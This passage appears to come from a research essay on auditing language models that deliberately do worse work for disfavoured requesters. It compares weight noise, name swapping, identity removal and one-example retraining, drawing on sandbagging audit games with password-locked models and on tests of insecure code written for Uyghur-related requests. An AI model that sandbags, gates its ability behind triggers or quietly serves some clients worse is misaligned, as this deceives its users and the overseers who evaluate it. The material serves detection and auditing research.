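The total is 800 runs instead of 10,000. The second stage has more draws per level than the original sweep because the direction of the noise often matters more than a small change in its size. The first stage should not be too strict, since the ARENA project found draws in which the score fell before it recovered. If the tester doesn't already suspect a particular name, they first have to test the unaltered model with all 20, which takes only 20 runs, or a few times as many with paraphrases.

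### Measuring work without a single right answer

Multiple-choice questions are convenient, but the disfavoured organisation in the payments example asked for a program. The code it received ran, so a test that checked only whether the code ran would have missed the problem. Eren and colleagues found a harmless example of a difference that pass rates miss. In the six combinations where models passed most tasks and coverage was complete, the requester's occupation always affected the code's length and number of comments, but never significantly affected the pass rate. The differences were tiny, about a fifth of a line of code, and the audit did not measure security.

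Counting security flaws can also mislead, because a program that does nothing has no flaws. *Decalage* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the functions written by four small code models were stubs, placeholders without working content. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), which scanned generated C and C++ with two automatic security tools, found that several models sometimes wrote no code and that some wrote far less than others. Noise could easily make a model write more stubs or less code. Suppose that for 100 disfavoured requests, the unaltered model writes 80 working programs, 24 of them with a security flaw. A noised copy writes 40 working programs, 12 of them flawed. The number of flawed programs has halved, but so has the number of working, secure programs, from 56 to 28. The number of working, secure programs is the one to use for D.

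The grader should examine the code and ignore the model's description of it. *Decalage* found that asking for secure code broadly changed the models' written reasoning but only partly changed their code. The reasoning often mentioned checks that a search of the code did not find.

Graders also must not know who requested the code. Before grading, somebody has to remove the requester's name from the comments, file names and sample data, and mix the answers from all the versions together. This applies to automatic graders too, because a language model may grade code differently if it mentions Tibet. Grading mistakes do less harm if they are equally common for every requester and version. If a grader is wrong 10% of the time about both good and bad programs, true scores of 0.80 and 0.60 become 0.74 and 0.58. The gap shrinks, but the top and bottom of the restoration fraction shrink by the same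 proportion, so R doesn't change. If the grader makes more mistakes about one requester's code, or about the odd code that noised models write, the errors no longer cancel. A human should therefore check a sample from every version, with and without noise.

An answer can also be poor because of what it leaves out. If a client needs ten facts and the model gives four, all of them true, a grader who checks only for errors gives full marks. For questions with several possible meanings, Zhang and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the answer that is right) and recall (the share of the right material that is in the answer):

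F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is 1, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.57. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a model as withholding information when it answers a question correctly for some users but not for others. A noise experiment should count refusals separately, because a copy that stops refusing the disfavoured requester but then writes insecure code is only a partial improvement.

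A higher score can come from worse work. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* reports that, on a test that asks for the type of a chemical reaction, adding noise to the model's output scored 42.7%, while adding noise to its weights scored 39.4%. Output noise scored higher because the model named the most common type more often. On a measure that counts every type equally, output noise scored 26.7% and weight noise scored 29.7%.

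Perhaps the most serious worry is that noise will ruin the model's ability to do long, difficult work before it disrupts the gate. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that harder benchmarks may depend on more fragile abilities, and name coding as an important next test. Their results hint at this problem. A single noise draw raised a sandbagging model's improvement ratio above anything seen in the honest version 96% of the time on school science questions, but only 58% of the time on GSM8k, which requires several steps of reasoning. Part of the difference may come from the honest Llama model's unusually high ratio on GSM8k, which gave the sandbagging model a higher ratio to exceed.

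The tester should group the tasks by length and report R for each group. A noised copy might close three-quarters of the gap on ten-line functions but fail on most 200-line programs for every requester. A single average would hide that failure, which matters because the disfavoured organisation needs the long programs.

### Results that would support each prediction

To test whether narrow underperformance is more fragile than broad underperformance, the tester needs a third version of the original model, trained to do poor work for everyone. Cedar and Oak differed in too many ways for this comparison. The broad and narrow models should learn from the same number of poor answers to the same tasks, and both should fall from 0.80 to 0.60. Since the broad model has no favoured requester, the control model's score can serve as F₀ for both.

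The tester can then count how many draws close at least half of the gap while lowering the score by no more than 0.05 for the control model and any favoured requester. If 12 of 200 draws do this for the narrow model and 3 of 200 for the broad one, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors. That would be decent evidence about those two models, but another pair trained in the same way might respond differently, so the experiment needs several pairs.

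| Prediction | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| A narrow condition is fragile | More draws restore the narrow model than the broad one, or they do so with less noise |
| A clear name with many contrasting examples makes a narrow condition robust | The narrow model's gap stays near 0.20 until both requesters' scores collapse |
| Noise disrupts whatever the latest training added | The disfavoured score often recovers, and the favoured score rarely falls to the disfavoured level |
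| Noise shifts the gate in both directions | Some draws restore the disfavoured requester, and others give the favoured requester the same poor work while the control model holds up |
| An inherited gap has no separate mechanism to disable | Both requesters' scores fall together, and apparent repairs disappear on new tasks |

Testing the second prediction requires more versions of the narrow model. One set could vary the number of training examples for the disfavoured name, and another could replace the name with a vague hint of nationality. If robustness comes from a clear cue and many contrasting examples, the models trained with the hint or with few examples should recover first as noise increases.

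Performance gaps created by an instruction are the easiest to test first, because they require no fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues told Llama-3-8B that at most a certain percentage of its answers should be correct and changed only that number between prompts. Noise raised performance by more than 10% at every setting below 70%. A tester could apply the same instruction to a single named client, choose the size of the gap, and compare the effect of noise with its effect when the instruction covers everybody. If noise restores performance about equally well in both cases, limiting the instruction to one client has made little difference to how easily noise disrupts it.

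If noise fails to restore the narrow model, the result is hard to interpret without trying the same noise on the broad model. If the broad model recovers, the narrow condition is probably more robust to noise. If neither recovers, the noise may have been too weak, or the task too easily disrupted by it, for the test to be informative.

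## What noise adds to swapping the requester's name and to retraining

If a tester already suspects that a model writes worse code for a particular client, the tester can send the same request under another client's name and compare the programs, which is much simpler than adding noise. If the programs under the other name are consistently better, the tester has confirmed the gap and shown that the model can write better code. The disfavoured client can also use the better program after changing the name back. Adding noise could at best achieve the same result after hundreds of runs, and it might damage the model.

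The name swap also works on models whose weights are private, whereas adding noise requires access to the weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out.

The objection is right whenever the tester knows the name and can change it without changing the task. Noise could still be useful if the tester doesn't know what sets off the bad work, or if the task makes no sense without the requester's identity.

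Published audits have used the two methods separately. CrowdStrike varied the client, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* added noise. A developer has the weights, so it could easily do both and publish the results in the model's system card, the document that describes the model's pre-release tests.

### When the tester doesn't know the cue

Noise can't improve bad work that no test prompt triggers, so it has no advantage merely because the disfavoured requester's name is unknown. If 1% of a company's requests come from the disfavoured client, a random sample of 100 requests has a 37% chance of including none from that client.

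Suppose the tester takes 1,000 real requests, 20 of them from the disfavoured client, and checks which answers improve under noise. If 5% of the ordinary answers and 20% of the disfavoured client's go from failing to passing, 53 answers improve, and four of them belong to that client. The client is then almost four times as common among the improved answers as among all the requests, but the tester still has to notice what those four have in common. Removing every client's name from the 1,000 requests and running them again would probably give a clearer result, because it doesn't risk damaging the model's ability.

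Testers can also try to get the model to reveal the cue. In a practice round before the auditing game, the blue team had the models generate system prompts and user messages from nothing, hoping that a password would appear. No password appeared, probably because the red team had trained the models only on the answers, not on the prompts that contained the password. A developer hiding a disfavoured name could take the same precaution.

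Some cues are indirect, such as a currency, an email domain or the way a person writes. A tester can replace these too, for example by rewriting the request in neutral English, but can't easily be sure of having found them all. If the tester misses one, running the original requests on the model with noise added might reveal something that rewriting doesn't.

### Removing identities before the model answers

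Zhang and colleagues turned the name swap into an automatic repair, which they call identity-robust generation. A small program finds phrases in the request that identify the user, such as "I am a high school student". For each phrase, a language model judges whether removing it would change the information needed for the answer. The system then deletes the irrelevant phrases or replaces them with a neutral word, and the model answers the rewritten request. The system can also adapt the answer's style to the user, but returns the neutral answer if a check finds that this changed the meaning.

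They tested this on three models with 18 identities and compared it with instructing the model not to use the user's identity. The table shows how much each method changed the average difference between identities.

| Test | Instruction to ignore identity | Removing the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 11% smaller | 77% smaller |
| Hard general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73% smaller | 89% smaller |
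| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 10% smaller | 73% smaller |
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 32% larger | 57% smaller |

The instruction's 73% on general knowledge comes almost entirely from gpt-oss-20B, which started with by far the largest differences. The instruction had almost no effect on the other two models. Removing the identity reduced the differences for every model on every test and didn't seem to make the answers worse. Llama 3.3 70B scored 80.5% on TruthfulQA with the identity removed and 80.3% when the prompts had never mentioned one.

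Zhang and colleagues also checked 500 rewritten requests by hand and agreed with 98.8% of them. One rewrite wrongly removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Another wrongly kept "full-time worker" when the question was about whether Americans in general work longer hours.

This is better evidence for a practical repair than anything published on noise and requester gaps. However, the gaps were mostly small, and nobody had trained them into the models on purpose. The method also covers only identities that the user states explicitly, and would need to be extended to company names. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the model will still do worse work whenever the method misses a cue to the requester's identity.

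### When the task needs the identity

Sometimes the identity is part of the task, as in a follow-up test where CrowdStrike used a prompt about Uyghurs to ask DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web application. The application had a sign-up form and an administrator's page but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the attempts, the application protected passwords badly or not at all. When the testers asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious.

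This comparison changes the subject of the website as well as the people it serves, so it is weaker than changing only the requester's name. A tester could add noise and see whether the Uyghur site starts checking logins, using the football site under the same noise as a control. But the football site starts out better and has less room to improve, so a larger gain for the Uyghur site wouldn't prove much.

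Splitting the task would often be easier. Code that checks a login doesn't depend on what the website is about, so the tester can ask for that code without mentioning Uyghurs. If the model writes it correctly, it has the ability. Noise is more useful when the identity affects every part of the work, as in a long report on a client's own history. If noise made many such reports more accurate, and the improvement held up on new reports, that would be decent evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

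### Retraining on one correct answer

A tester with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model on examples of good work, and in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* a single example was enough. The researchers chose a question that the suspect model kept getting wrong and trained it up to 64 times on a correct solution from Claude Opus 4, a stronger model. They tested the suspect model at several points during training and kept the version with the highest score. The table compares some of the results with the scores when the researchers used the password. Baobab and Maple are two of the harmless decoys from the game.

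| Model and task | Before | After one example | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, capture-the-flag | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Cedar, expert science questions | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Oak, capture-the-flag | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Original Llama, capture-the-flag | 0.57 | 0.63 | |
| Baobab, expert science questions | 0.55 | 0.65 | |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 0.28 | 0.98 | |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | 0.05 | 0.59 | |

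On every task where Cedar or Oak underperformed, retraining raised the score above what the password achieved. Noise recovered much less. The researchers judged that, with great effort, noise might have come close to the retraining results, but it would also have produced false alarms.

Retraining also produced false alarms. It raised Baobab's tic-tac-toe score by 70 points, even though Baobab wasn't hiding anything. Copying the moves in the example could explain that gain, because the opponent always plays the same way. But Baobab also gained ten points on expert science questions, where copying wouldn't help.

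Oak's gain is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Retraining raised its score by 36 points, although the password raised it by only 13. The original Llama also improved with one example, and it ended at almost the same score as Oak. Retraining therefore seems to have removed the lock, repaired some accidental damage and taught Oak a little more about the task. A tester who didn't know the password would have greatly overestimated how much the lock lowered Oak's score.

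The choice of training example matters when the underperformance is narrow. Training Cedar on an expert science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. Training Oak on a reasoning question raised its reasoning score by seven points but didn't improve its capture-the-flag score. This suggests, only by analogy, that training a model on more good work for favoured requesters would not help a disfavoured one. The analogy is loose because Oak's two tasks were very different, whereas two clients may want the same kind of program. Still, the model already does good work under the favoured name, so training on those examples would correct little.

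The examples probably need to include the disfavoured name. If the tester can swap names, the model can produce these examples itself. The tester asks for a program under the favoured name, checks it, replaces the favoured name with the disfavoured one and trains the model on the result. This weakens one of the main arguments for noise, that it doesn't require examples of good work. Nobody appears to have tried this kind of retraining on a requester gap, but the results of the auditing game suggest it is more likely to work than noise.

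Retraining can fail too. The researchers warn that a model that strategically holds back might do well during training and still underperform elsewhere. They also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which almost eliminated refusals but didn't improve the scores of Cedar or Oak. So training a model to stop refusing a disfavoured client may not improve the poor code it writes for them.

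Probes trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity were also less useful for the narrow case, giving some signal on Cedar and none on Oak.

### What a gain or a failure would show

Suppose noise improves the model's work for the disfavoured requester on new tasks, while its score for the favoured requester and the control model's score stay about the same. This would show that the model had ability it wasn't using for the disfavoured requester. The gap could still be unintentional, since noise can also help a model that underperforms by accident.

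A gain from noise is weak evidence about intent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a gap is deliberate. Suppose also that noise closes 60% of deliberate gaps and 40% of unintended ones. (These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real rates.) If noise then closes the gap, the chance that the gap is deliberate rises only to 27%. The auditor would need other evidence about intent, such as the training data, the system prompt or the developer's records.

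If noise doesn't help, that doesn't clear the model. If the tester measured a gap without noise, the disfavoured client is still getting worse code. Noise may not have helped because the tester used the wrong amount or too few draws, or because the gate is too robust.

If noise fails to improve the model's work, the strength of that evidence that the model lacks the ability depends on how likely the noise was to work. Suppose the tester can't swap the name and thinks it equally likely that the model is holding back and that it lacks the ability. If each draw of noise has a 2.3% chance of switching off a gate, five failed draws lower the probability that the model is holding back only from 50% to 47%, while a hundred lower it to 9%. If the gate is more robust and each draw has only a 0.13% chance, even a hundred failed draws leave the probability at 47%. Since the tester doesn't know how robust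 the gate is, failed draws should seldom change the tester's estimate by much.

### Using a noised model as a repair

If one noised copy does good work for the disfavoured client, the model's operator could in principle use it in place of the original. It would cost no more to run, but the noise would also affect every other user.

Gan and Isola measured how much a noised copy's success on one task reveals about the others. They ranked 500 noised copies of each model on seven tasks covering mathematics, code, creative writing and chemistry, then calculated

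D = 1 − (the average correlation between the rankings on different tasks).

D is 0 if the same copies do best on every task, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task is unrelated to its rank on another. D increased with model size. So an operator who picks the copy that writes the best payment code for one client can't assume it will do well at anything else, especially if the model is large.

Even a small loss for other users could outweigh the benefit. If the disfavoured client sends 2% of requests and its success rate rises by 20 points, a fall of just over 0.4 points for everybody else cancels the gain in the average success rate. A test with a few hundred tasks could easily miss a loss that small. An operator who knew about the loss might still accept it for the sake of fairness.

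In some models, noise weakens refusal before it damages other abilities, so a noised copy that treats the client fairly might also help with harmful requests. It might even do worse work for a client that the original served well. The operator would have to repeat the model's safety tests on the noised copy, as after any other change to the weights.

The operator could limit these side effects by sending only the disfavoured client's requests to the noised copy. But that requires knowing which client is disfavoured and recognising its requests, and an operator who can do that can usually remove the client's name and use the original model.
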